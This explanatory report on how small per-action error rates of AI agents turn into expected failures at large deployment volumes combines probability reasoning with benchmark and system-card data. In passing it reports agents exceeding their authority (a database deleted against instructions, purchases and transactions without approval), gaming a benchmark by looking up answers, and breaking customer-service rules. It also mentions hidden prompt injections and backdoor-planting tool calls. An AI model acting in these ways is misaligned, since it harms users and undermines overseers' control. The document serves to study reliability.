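# Small error rates across millions of AI agent actions: expected harm, tolerable reliability and the limits of testing

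## Agent actions, errors and the volumes involved

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files, send messages or pay bills. Agents sometimes do the wrong thing, and how much this matters depends on how often it happens and how many actions they take in total. Companies now run so many copies of the same agent that even a very low error rate can produce errors regularly. Anyone who deploys agents on this scale has to decide what error rate is tolerable and then find out whether the agents meet it, which is hard when errors are too rare to show up in an ordinary test.

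A programmer uses a hypothetical coding agent, which gets one action in 100,000 wrong, for one session of about 40 actions a day. That session length is realistic. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude Code agent, reports about four exchanges in a typical session and around ten actions per prompt. The programmer would wait 2,500 days on average, nearly seven years, for a wrong action, and could reasonably call the agent reliable. If the company that operates the agent has 250,000 such sessions a day across all its customers, the agent takes ten million actions a day and gets about a hundred of them wrong.

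### Terms

| Term | Meaning | In coding | In customer service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | A language model with tools that let it act | A program that reads a company's code, changes it and runs the tests | A program that answers customers, looks up their orders and issues refunds |
| Action | One step by which an agent affects something outside its own text, usually a tool call | Deleting a directory | Issuing a refund |
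| Run | The whole sequence of actions an agent takes on one task | Everything from the request to fix a login bug to the finished change | Everything from a customer's complaint to the closed case |
| Error | An action that is wrong in a stated way | Deleting a directory that had nothing to do with the task | Refunding the wrong order |
| Harm | An error that has taken effect and caused someone a loss | The directory held the only copy of a week's work | The money goes to a stranger, who keeps it |

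A tool call is a short structured request, such as a command name and its arguments, that the model writes and the surrounding software executes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools for taking actions, such as running code and sending messages to other agents.

A per-action error rate, the probability that one action is wrong, means little unless its author states which errors and which kind of use it covers. Suppose a coding agent mistypes a command, reads the error message and gets it right on the next try. Someone who counts every failed command as an error will arrive at a fairly high rate, while someone who counts only the destruction of data outside the task may find no errors in the same log. An agent that rarely makes mistakes on small edits to a tidy codebase may make them much more often when it moves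 a live database. Whether an error causes harm depends largely on things outside the agent, such as whether a backup exists or a colleague notices in time.

Errors in this sense are accidents. Attackers can also make an agent act wrongly by hiding instructions in a web page, but they choose when to attack and can repeat whatever worked, so the error rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to how often they succeed.

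### The action as a unit

Actions are easy to count because the software that executes tool calls can log each one, and an operator can add up the log without working out what the agent was trying to achieve. People also often supervise agents action by action. Claude Code, for example, asks its user to approve each action by default. Anthropic studied single tool calls because it cannot reliably tell which requests from a customer's software belong to the same run.

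Actions vary widely in their effects. Opening a file and sending a signed contract to a client each count as one tool call. Under the strict definition, opening a file isn't an action because it affects nothing, but published statistics on agents generally include such steps. The effect of a single call also depends on how the tools are built. One command can delete one file or ten thousand, and a script started with one call can email every customer on a list.

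Runs differ as much as actions do. One may contain three actions and another three thousand, and at the same error rate per action, we should expect about a thousand times as many errors in the longer run. Length also varies within one product. In the sessions that Anthropic examined, a prompt from a user whom the classifier rated a novice typically led to about five actions and one from an expert to about twelve, while some prompts led to more than 100. An operator who knows only that a hundred actions went wrong yesterday therefore can't tell how many customers were affected. The errors could have been spread across a hundred customers or all occurred in one customer's very long run.

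Some failures can't be traced to a single wrong action. A support agent that never passes on a customer's report of a smoking battery may have made no wrong call, so a count of wrong actions will miss the failure. The count may well also miss a failure caused by a combination of actions. For example, an agent's task may require it to open a confidential file and later send a client a summary. If the summary contains something from the file, a reviewer who looks at either call alone will see nothing wrong.

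The action is still a useful unit, but a total is much more informative with a breakdown of what the actions were.

### What the actions are

The most detailed public breakdown is in Anthropic's February 2026 study. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other businesses use to build software on Claude models. Privacy rules kept its researchers from reading the calls, so they had Claude do it. Using each call's context, including the developer's standing instructions and the conversation so far, Claude rated how risky the action was and how independently the agent was working, each from 1 to 10. It also judged whether a human was involved. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores.

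On these classifications, 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of calls appeared to be irreversible, and Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

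Most clusters scored low on risk. Sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7, deploying bug fixes to live web applications 3.6, and retrieving patients' medical records 4.4. The riskiest cluster Anthropic lists, planting disguised backdoors that leak access keys, scored 6.0. The company believes that many such calls were security tests.

The 0.8% rate of irreversible actions comes to about 8,000 calls in the sample. At the same rate, a fleet that takes ten million actions a day would take 80,000 irreversible ones, most of them presumably correct.

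Sampling error in the 0.8% figure is small, since with almost a million calls the standard error is about a hundredth of a percentage point. Misclassification is a bigger concern because irreversible calls are rare. If Claude wrongly marked one in every 200 reversible calls as irreversible, those mistakes would make up more than half of the 0.8%. Marking irreversible calls as reversible would have the opposite effect, making the measured share too low. Anthropic validated the classifications against internal data where it could. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound. The share with human involvement also varied by task, from 87% for the simplest to 67% for highly complex ones, where a person would have to approve far more steps.

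Anthropic states other limits, which could skew the results in different directions. The data come from one provider, and agents on other companies' models may do a different mix of work. The classifier labelled each call without access to the rest of the run. Some actions may have been simulated (Anthropic can't tell whether a financial trade that Claude ordered went through), which would make the real share of risky actions smaller than it looks. Customers may also have people review the results later, which Anthropic can't see. Because Anthropic sampled calls rather than runs, long jobs with many repeated file edits make up more of the sample than short ones. That weighting is right for estimating errors per action, but not for estimating how many deployments carry serious risk.

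The large share of software work probably makes agents look safer than they would in other fields. As Anthropic points out, people can test and review code before release, so they catch an agent's mistakes comparatively easily. In law, medicine or finance, checking the output may take considerable effort. If agents spread into those fields, the same error rate could do more damage, and the shares from early 2026 would no longer describe what agents do.

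Anthropic's study measured what the agents did and how closely people appeared to supervise them, but not how often the agents' actions were wrong.

### How many actions agents take

No large provider appears to publish the total number of actions its agents take. OpenAI publishes user numbers, Anthropic publishes averages from samples, and the software company Salesforce publishes a total in its own unit, which is broader than an action. Any figure for actions per day has to be inferred from these self-reported measurements.

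OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had more than 5 million weekly users at the start of June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI's Agents Reach 10 Million Users After ChatGPT Work Debut* reported that in July the company counted 10 million users for Codex together with ChatGPT Work, an agent for a wider range of tasks. By the end of September the two products had more than 35 million weekly users, according to a figure from OpenAI's developer conference reported in Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). The sevenfold rise since June is partly due to the addition of ChatGPT Work, since the June figure covers Codex alone.

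*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed OpenAI's internal usage data and found that 60.3% of Codex turns (a turn is one prompt and the work that follows it) called at least one external tool in the week before 11 June. As a deliberately low estimate, if each of the 35 million users sends one prompt a week and 60.3% of those prompts lead to a single tool call, the total is about 3 million actions a day. If each user instead has one 40-action session a week, like the sessions in Claude Code, the total is 200 million a day. Neither figure is a measurement, and the second uses an average from a competitor's product. The range is wide, but the ten million in the opening example is nearer the low end.

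Heavy users could make the real total much higher. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours on 11 June, while employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day by running several agents at once. This was still uncommon in other organisations, where about two thirds of users never had two turns running at the same time during the week of the study. OpenAI's staff face no usage limits and know the tools unusually well, so they are a poor guide to how typical customers use agents today, though perhaps a better guide to how customers will use them in a few years. OpenAI's own use kept rising. By October its agents were working 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5, and more than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once, according to the Russian-language report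 *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

Estimates based on prompts also leave out agents that act without one. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reported that in December OpenAI extended its "dots" to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan. Dots are always-on agents that watch a user's email and calendar and act unasked. They can sign in to websites with the user's permission and pay for purchases, but the user has to confirm every payment.

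Less data is available for Anthropic. The Claude Code study covers a sample of about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. At 40 actions per session, the sample alone would contain about 16 million actions. It excludes non-interactive use, in which no person exchanges prompts with the agent, and which Anthropic says makes up a substantial share of activity.

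Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, comes closest to publishing a total for agent actions. It counts "Agentic Work Units", which Salesforce's *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?* defines as a prompt processed, a chain of reasoning completed or a tool invoked. Only invoking a tool is clearly an action. Salesforce reported 7.2 billion units for the three months to 31 October 2026, or about 78 million a day, up from 1.6 billion in the first quarter of its financial year. Part of that growth comes from two newly included agents, Fin and Qualified. The total also covers much more than the agents that customers build with Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product. Salesforce put those agents at 734 million units as of April 2026, when the whole platform had reached about 3.8 billion. If both figures are running totals, the Agentforce agents accounted for roughly a fifth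 of the units.

Salesforce attributes 232 million of these units to service agents in the first quarter, or about 2.6 million a day. This is the part of the count closest to the customer-service examples. If every unit were an action and one in 100,000 went wrong, those agents would make about 26 errors a day, and the whole platform, at its autumn volume, would make about 780.

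## From a small rate to an expected number of failures

If agents take ten million actions a day and get one in 100,000 wrong, they make an average of 100 errors a day. This average over many such days is the expected count. The probability of at least one error can be far from the expected count and rests on different assumptions, though the two are easy to confuse.

### The expected count

Suppose we log a 1 for every wrong action and a 0 for every correct one. An action that goes wrong with probability p adds p to the total on average, because it adds 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The total over N actions is the number of errors. Since the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, the expected number of errors is N × p. If some actions are riskier than others, it is the sum of the error probabilities of all N actions.

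This calculation holds even if the errors are not independent, meaning that one error can change the chance of another. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Expectation* (2010), a chapter from a mathematics course for computer scientists, illustrates this with two dice. Their average total is 7 even if they are glued together, as long as each die remains fair.

Suppose two fleets each take ten million actions a day and get an average of one in 100,000 wrong, or a hundred errors a day. In the first fleet, errors are independent, so at least one is practically certain on any given day. In the second, a fault causes 10,000 errors on one day in a hundred and there are no others, so any given day has a 99% chance of being free of errors. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on how the company runs its online services, similarly notes that a constant low rate of failures and an occasional full outage can produce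 the same number of errors but have very different effects on the business.

### The probability of at least one error

The usual formula for the probability of at least one error assumes that errors are independent. Each action goes right with probability 1 − p, and independence means these probabilities multiply, so all N actions go right with probability (1 − p)^N. At least one goes wrong with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For small p, 1 − p is almost equal to e^(−p), so the probability of at least one error is close to 1 − e^(−Np), which depends only on the expected number of errors, Np.

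Each cell below shows the expected number of errors, followed by the probability of at least one. Where a cell has no percentage, that probability is less than one part in 10⁴³ below 100%.

| Error rate p | N = 10⁴ | N = 10⁵ | N = 10⁶ | N = 10⁷ | N = 10⁸ | N = 10⁹ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻³ | 10 (99.995%) | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 (63%) | 10 (99.995%) | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
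| 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 (9.5%) | 1 (63%) | 10 (99.995%) | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 (1%) | 0.1 (9.5%) | 1 (63%) | 10 (99.995%) | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.001 (0.1%) | 0.01 (1%) | 0.1 (9.5%) | 1 (63%) | 10 (99.995%) | 100 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.0001 (0.01%) | 0.001 (0.1%) | 0.01 (1%) | 0.1 (9.5%) | 1 (63%) | 10 (99.995%) |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.00001 (0.001%) | 0.0001 (0.01%) | 0.001 (0.1%) | 0.01 (1%) | 0.1 (9.5%) | 1 (63%) |

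At an error rate of one in a million, a million actions produce one error on average, but the chance of at least one error is only 63%. Over ten million actions, that chance rises to 99.995%.

When the expected number of errors is well below one, it nearly equals the probability of at least one error. An expected count of 0.01, for example, means about a 1% chance of an error. When the expected count is above about ten, the probability is too close to 100% to be informative. If a fleet takes ten million actions a day, cutting the error rate from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ reduces the expected number of errors from 100 a day to 10, but the probability of at least one error that day only falls from practically 100% to 99.995%. Knowing that an error is almost certain in a large fleet therefore doesn't help distinguish good agents from bad ones.

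If an agent errs with probability p at each action, it takes 1/p actions on average to reach the first error. MIT OpenCourseWare derives this by considering the first action. It adds one to the count, and with probability 1 − p it is correct and the wait starts again. The average wait W therefore satisfies W = 1 + (1 − p)W, so W = 1/p.

This gives the programmer's average wait of 2,500 days at 40 actions a day, but individual waits vary widely. If many programmers used the agent this way, about 14% would meet an error in their first year, and half would meet one within 4.7 years. The whole fleet, at ten million actions a day, would make its first error after about 14 minutes on average.

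### How much the count varies from day to day

If errors are independent and individually rare, the number in a day approximately follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k errors is then e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!, where λ (lambda) is the expected count N × p and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. When the expected count is one, there is a 37% chance of no errors, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of more. The approximation also works when actions have different error rates, as long as each rate is small.

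The standard deviation of a Poisson distribution is the square root of its mean, λ. If a fleet is expected to make 100 errors a day, the standard deviation is 10, so the fleet will make between 80 and 120 errors on about 19 days in 20. With an expected count of 10, the range is 4 to 16, which is much wider relative to the average. With an expected count of 10,000, the daily count rarely differs from the average by more than 2%.

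This gives operators a simple check. If a fleet that averages 100 errors a day makes 150 one day, chance is very unlikely to explain the increase. Either the error rate has gone up or the errors have a common cause.

### Nines, defects per million and Six Sigma

Engineers often state reliability as the number of nines in the success rate, which is −log₁₀(p). Each extra nine cuts the error rate p by a factor of ten. Manufacturers more often count defects per million opportunities, which is p × 1,000,000.

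| Nines | Success rate | Defects per million | Expected errors in ten million actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 99% | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 99.999% | 10 | 100 |
| 6 | 99.9999% | 1 | 10 |

Success rates with many nines look similar even when their failure counts differ greatly. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap between three and five nines (99.9% and 99.999%) as an order-of-magnitude difference in failures, but its example of 1,000 failures against 10 is a difference of two orders of magnitude.

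If volume grows tenfold, an agent needs one more nine of reliability to keep the expected number of failures the same. It is unclear how hard that is. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, said in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that every nine takes the same amount of work, but Google warns that one improvement in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the one before. Both are rules of thumb from experience with other kinds of system, and neither comes with data that would settle the question for agents.

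Six Sigma, a quality-control method that began at Motorola in the 1980s, has a target of 3.4 defects per million. Sigma is the symbol for a standard deviation. Suppose a factory rejects axles that are too thick or too thin. If both limits are six standard deviations from the average diameter, and the diameters follow the normal bell curve, about two axles in a billion will fall outside the limits. The 3.4 per million is about 1,700 times higher because it assumes that the average drifts by 1.5 standard deviations towards one limit in the long run. That leaves 4.5 standard deviations between the average and that limit, and 3.4 values in a million lie beyond it.

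There is little evidence for the 1.5 figure. According to iSixSigma, a site for quality professionals, Motorola found from years of process data that the drift was typically between 1.4 and 1.6 standard deviations. A statistician writing for GIGAcalculator, an online calculator site, argues that nothing justifies applying Motorola's figure to other companies' processes, which may drift much further. Even Harry and Schroeder call the adjustment a "fudge factor" in their book on the method, which iSixSigma quotes.

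An agent's action has no measurement, such as a diameter, to compare with a limit, so a sigma level for an agent only restates its error rate. At 3.4 defects per million, or about five and a half nines, a fleet taking ten million actions a day would make 34 errors. The reason for the adjustment still applies to agents, because an error rate measured over a few weeks may understate the rate over the following year.

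### Actions, runs, users and hours

The number of nines also depends on what the operator counts as one opportunity for error. Google generally measures its own availability by the share of requests that succeed rather than by time, because a service spread around the world is nearly always working somewhere. By this measure, a service with 2.5 million requests a day and a 99.99% target can fail up to 250 requests a day and still meet it.

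An agent's reliability can differ by several nines depending on the unit used to measure it. The figures below all describe the same fleet, which takes ten million actions a day and has an error rate of one in 100,000 actions, assuming errors are independent. Each run has 40 actions, and each user starts one run a day.

| Unit | Actions per unit | Units without an error | Nines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
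| One action | 1 | 99.999% | 5 |
| One run | 40 | 99.96% | 3.4 |
| One second of the whole fleet | 116 | 99.88% | 2.9 |
| One user's year | 14,600 | 86% | 0.9 |
| One hour of the whole fleet | 417,000 | 1.6% | 0.01 |

An operator can also add nines to an agent's reported reliability by counting more harmless steps as actions. Suppose an agent sends one email per thousand actions and addresses one email in a thousand to the wrong person. Its reliability is three nines per email (99.9%) but six nines per action (99.9999%), though the number of misaddressed emails is the same.

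An estimate of expected failures can be wrong if the rate and the volume use different units. The tianpan.co blog post *1% Error Rate, 10 Million Users* says that a 1% error rate at 10 million users means 100,000 bad outcomes a day. That is right only if each user makes one request a day. If each made ten, there would be a million bad outcomes a day, and if each made one a week, there would be about 14,000 a day.

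Even with consistent units, the same error rate can look very different to a customer and a provider. In a guest post for VentureBeat, the engineer Nikhil Mungel considers a ten-step workflow that runs ten times a day. If each step succeeds 99.99% of the time, the workflow fails about once every 3.3 months, and Mungel thinks it starts to feel like dependable business software at that rate. A provider with a thousand such customers would see ten failures a day.

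Amazon's storage service S3 is a more extreme case. It is designed so that each object, such as a stored file, has a 99.999999999% chance (eleven nines) of surviving the year. Last Week in AWS, a publication about Amazon's cloud business, quotes the company as saying that a customer with ten million objects can expect to lose one every 10,000 years. But AWS says that S3 now holds more than 700 trillion objects. If S3 met its target exactly, Amazon would expect to lose about 7,000 of them a year. This figure is calculated from a design target, so the real number could be higher or lower.

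### The argument in premises

People who warn about agents at scale often argue from these numbers that harm is practically inevitable. Set out step by step, the argument is:

1. Every action has a non-zero error rate.
2. The rate stays the same as volume grows.
3. The volume is very large.
4. Some errors cause harm.
5. Therefore harm is nearly certain.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a non-zero rate can still be negligible. At an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵, a fleet taking ten million actions a day would make about one error every 270,000 years. The argument holds only if the expected number of harmful errors is well above one and those errors are not all concentrated in a few days.

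The premise that AI agents take a very large number of actions is easy to accept, since even a deliberately low estimate for two OpenAI products came to about 3 million actions a day. Whether an error causes harm depends largely on what happens after it. The claims left to examine are that the error rate is never zero and that it stays the same as volume grows.

### Can the error rate be exactly zero?

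An operator can make some errors impossible. If a customer-service agent has no tool for issuing refunds and no other way to move money, its rate of wrong refunds is zero at any volume. The software that executes the agent's tool calls has to enforce this restriction. An instruction never to issue refunds may make wrong refunds rarer, but the agent can still issue one.

Ruling out an outcome is harder than removing a tool. A coding agent without a delete command may still be able to overwrite a file with an empty one, and an agent without an email tool may be able to send mail from a script. Limits on single actions have similar gaps. A cap of $100 per refund prevents a single $10,000 refund, but the agent could still issue a hundred refunds of $100.

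The restriction itself can fail. Suppose one customer in a thousand misconfigures it, and an unrestricted agent makes the error once in 100,000 actions. If every customer's agents are equally active, the overall rate is one in 100 million, or one error every ten days at ten million actions a day. That is a thousandth of the rate without the restriction, but all the remaining errors fall on the customers who misconfigured it.

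Taking away a permission can also create new chances for error. An agent that can't issue refunds has to pass them to a person, and it may pass on the wrong order number or forget to pass anything on. In VentureBeat, Mungel advises setting which tools an agent may use at each stage and making read-only or reversible actions the default. An agent that can only read files can't damage them, but it can still misreport their contents. These precautions are sensible, but Mungel gives no measurements of how much they reduce errors.

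A clean test record doesn't establish that an error rate is zero if the error remains possible. Kim and colleagues tested three small language models on school maths problems, using about 100,000 variants of each problem made by changing names and numbers. They left out the results for some problems because a model's failure rate was "potentially non-zero but undetectable" within their budget.

Some kinds of error therefore have a rate of zero, but an agent with enough access to be useful can almost certainly still make others. The important question is whether the rate of those errors is small compared with 1/N, and the argument in premises assumes without support that it isn't.

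### Does the rate stay the same as volume grows?

An agent's overall error rate is the average of its error rates in different kinds of use, weighted by each kind's share of the actions. The overall rate can therefore change when the mix of uses changes, even if the agent stays the same.

Suppose a coding agent gets one action in a million wrong on routine edits and one in a thousand wrong when it moves a live database. If database work makes up 0.1% of its actions, the overall error rate is about two in a million, so the expected number of errors in a million actions is about two. The agent then becomes popular with larger companies, its volume grows tenfold and the share of database work rises to 1%. The expected number of errors is now about 110, compared with the 20 predicted by multiplying the old count by ten.

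Averages can be this sensitive in real models too. On one of the maths problems that Kim and colleagues used, about 82% of the errors made by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, running at its low reasoning setting, came from variants in which one particular fraction was 2/7. The researchers weighted every variant equally, but a user would see a much higher error rate if 2/7 came up often in their work, and a much lower one if it never did. These were small models answering maths questions, so the exact share is weak evidence about agents at work.

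When usage grows but the kinds of tasks stay the same, the old error rate is a reasonable guide. This would be true if, for example, a company ran the same nightly job for ten times as many customers. But an error rate measured on Codex in June would be a poor guide to September, when OpenAI's total also included ChatGPT Work and its wider range of tasks.

Growth in use can also lower the error rate, because it exposes more faults for developers to fix. Karpathy told Patel that products in real use run into "different pockets of behavior that need patching". He roughly estimated that Tesla's self-driving gained two or three nines of reliability in about five years.

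The expected number of failures rises only if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. Salesforce's count of work units grew 4.5-fold in two quarters. At the pace Karpathy recalls from Tesla, the error rate would fall by at most about half over the same six months, so the expected number of failures would more than double. Agents may well improve faster than cars did, since developers can replace the underlying model every few months, but a new model can make mistakes that the old one didn't.

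## Error rates measured in current agents

The examples so far assume that an agent gets one action in 100,000 wrong, but published measurements rarely count actions. Researchers usually give an agent a set of tasks and report the share it completes. AI companies report how often a model did something it shouldn't have, in a test or in internal use. The error rates range from 83% of tasks, for the weakest agent in one study, to fewer than one model output in 10,000. Much of that spread comes from differences in what people counted, and some from differences between models.

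### The Princeton study

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer, changes bookings or issues refunds in a database, and passes if the database ends up in the right state. The team also used 165 questions from GAIA, which people find fairly easy but which can take several steps, such as searching the web, opening a spreadsheet and running code. The agent passes if its answer matches the correct one.

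The team ran every task five times under the same conditions. It then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with simulated failures in about a fifth of the tool calls, and with changed data formats. After each task, the team asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. The team calculated twelve measures from these runs, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | What it captures |
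| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Choice of actions | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action in similar proportions |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether the runs take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How little the cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, as a share of normal accuracy |
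| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when data formats change, as a share of normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy when the instructions are reworded, as a share of normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent succeeds about 80% of the time when it says it is 80% confident |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether it is more confident on tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong |
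| Predictability | Brier score | One minus the average squared gap between its confidence and the result (1 or 0) |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which it breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the breaches are when it does break one |

The benchmarks had flaws. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so the Princeton team used only the remaining 26. On GAIA, agents could inflate their scores by looking up answers. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's companion website, they could sometimes find the answers in a file they could access or on a public website, until the team blocked both routes. Flaws like these matter more as agents improve, because even a perfect agent will appear to fail 1% of its tasks if 1% of the answer keys are wrong.

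### Consistency between runs

The team scores outcome consistency on each task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded, and then averages the scores over all tasks. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly.

Suppose two agents each attempt the same five tasks five times. Agent A always succeeds at three of them and always fails at the other two. Agent B succeeds in three runs out of five on every task. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but agent A scores 1 for consistency, while agent B scores (1.2 − 1)², or 0.04. A developer can keep agent A away from the two tasks it can't do, but agent B could fail at any of the five. If the task is deciding on refunds, agent B could give different answers to two customers with identical claims.

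An agent can be consistent and still fail most of its tasks. In November 2026, the least accurate agent on the tracker completed 16.7% of its tasks but scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, because it failed so often. An agent that completed 50.3% scored 0.55, the lowest of the 15 agents.

The highest score was 0.87. With five runs, a task scores 0.36 if one run differs from the other four and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. At a score of 0.87, the runs therefore disagreed on 14% to 20% of tasks. For the agent that scored 0.55, they disagreed on 47% to 70%.

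Older figures from the same project are too low because the formula in the first version of the paper gave a score of zero to every task on which the runs weren't unanimous. Readers later pointed out the mistake. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave a range of 30% to 75% in *New Paper*, a blog post about that version.

The corrected scores may still be too high, because the team set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero where a model allowed it. Developers who use a higher setting to get better results may see more variation. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

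### Success on every attempt

Developers often report pass@k, the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in k attempts. A stricter measure, pass^k, is the share it solves in all k attempts. Rabanser and colleagues credit pass^k to Yao and colleagues, who introduced τ-bench in 2024.

Pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts at a task succeeds, can be much higher than pass^5, the chance that all five succeed. If an agent has a 90% chance of solving each task and its attempts are independent, its pass@5 is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%, and its pass^5 is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If it always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the others, both measures are 90%. Pass@5 matters to a programmer who can test five versions of a program and keep one that works, while pass^5 matters to an airline whose agent handles the same request from five customers.

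Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* tested 18 models on routine business tasks. The best, GPT-5.5 at its maximum reasoning effort, had a pass^5 of 52%. The most generous scoring raised its result only to about 60%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 36%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model with openly available weights, reached 33%. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and has since released a more capable model. Toloka sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

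### Reliability compared with accuracy

The Princeton team's overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Scores on the tracker ranged from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where the team found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors.

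Most agents coped well when a tool failed or a data format changed. Rewording the instructions had a larger effect. The worst-affected agent lost 24% of its accuracy and the least affected lost 4%. Newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately, but many still gave confidence scores that didn't separate their right answers from their wrong ones. The most accurate agent on the tracker scored 0.54 for discrimination, where guessing would score 0.5. An operator who sent its least confident answers to a human reviewer would catch few more mistakes than one who sent randomly chosen answers.

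The claim that reliability lags accuracy depends partly on how the team defined the reliability score. An agent that always says it is certain has a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so an overconfident agent's reliability rises when it gets more answers right. Most of the difference between the highest and lowest reliability scores on the tracker comes from the Brier component. Consistency and robustness differ much less, which supports the team's view that they don't come automatically with accuracy. But the robustness scores were already close to 1, so they had little room to improve.

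In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues discuss ways they could be wrong. One is that reliability keeps rising in a straight line, which would bring agents to 100% within three years. They think this is unlikely because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Another is that accuracy becomes so high that the pattern of the remaining failures no longer matters. For high-stakes work without supervision, they think that would take three to five nines (99.9% to 99.999%), and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to get there. This figure seems to be a success rate per task. If so, the fleet in the opening example, with its 250,000 runs a day, would have 250 failed runs a day at three nines and two or three at five.

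### Broken rules and wrong charges

An agent can fail a task harmlessly, for instance by giving up, so the Princeton team measured rule violations separately. On τ-bench, the rules forbade changing a booking without the customer's consent, charging or refunding the wrong amount, skipping identity checks and giving in to customers who pressed for an exception. The team used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to judge from the record of each run whether the agent had broken a rule and how seriously.

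Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach across all the models. On the tracker, the share of tasks with at least one breach ranged from 1% for the best agent to 33% for the worst, and the newest models generally did best. Most breaches were of low or moderate severity.

These rates are too coarse to measure rare errors well. On τ-bench, five runs of each of 26 tasks make 130 runs, so a single breach is a rate of 0.8%. The team also warns that the judge, GPT-4o, may be unreliable. If it wrongly flagged one run in a hundred, an agent that never broke a rule would appear to have a breach rate of 1%.

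A breach doesn't necessarily cause harm either. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that skips the identity check because the caller already has a booking reference. If the caller is the account holder, nobody is harmed, but a stranger who guessed a reference could get into the account the same way.

The team calculates its safety score by multiplying the probability of a breach by the average severity of breaches and subtracting the result from 1. It leaves this score out of the overall average because severe breaches are rare, and an average would hide them. An agent that behaves perfectly in 99% of tasks and causes a catastrophe in the rest would score 0.99 for safety. If safety were one of four equally weighted parts, those catastrophes would lower the overall score by only 0.0025. Even a separate safety score can hide breaches. One agent on the tracker broke a rule in about 1%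 of its tasks, mostly in minor ways, and its safety score rounds to 1.00.

### Harmful actions in system cards

AI agents have caused harm in several well-known incidents. An assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the user's approval. Calculating an error rate from such cases would also require knowing how many actions the same agents took without incident.

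AI companies publish some error rates in system cards, which describe their tests of new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests in realistic office software, such as email, web browsers and sales applications. OpenAI made the tasks easy to get wrong by including ambiguous instructions, easily confused files and complicated permissions, but each task could be completed safely. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the agent when to stop and ask the user and is on by default for users.

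| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
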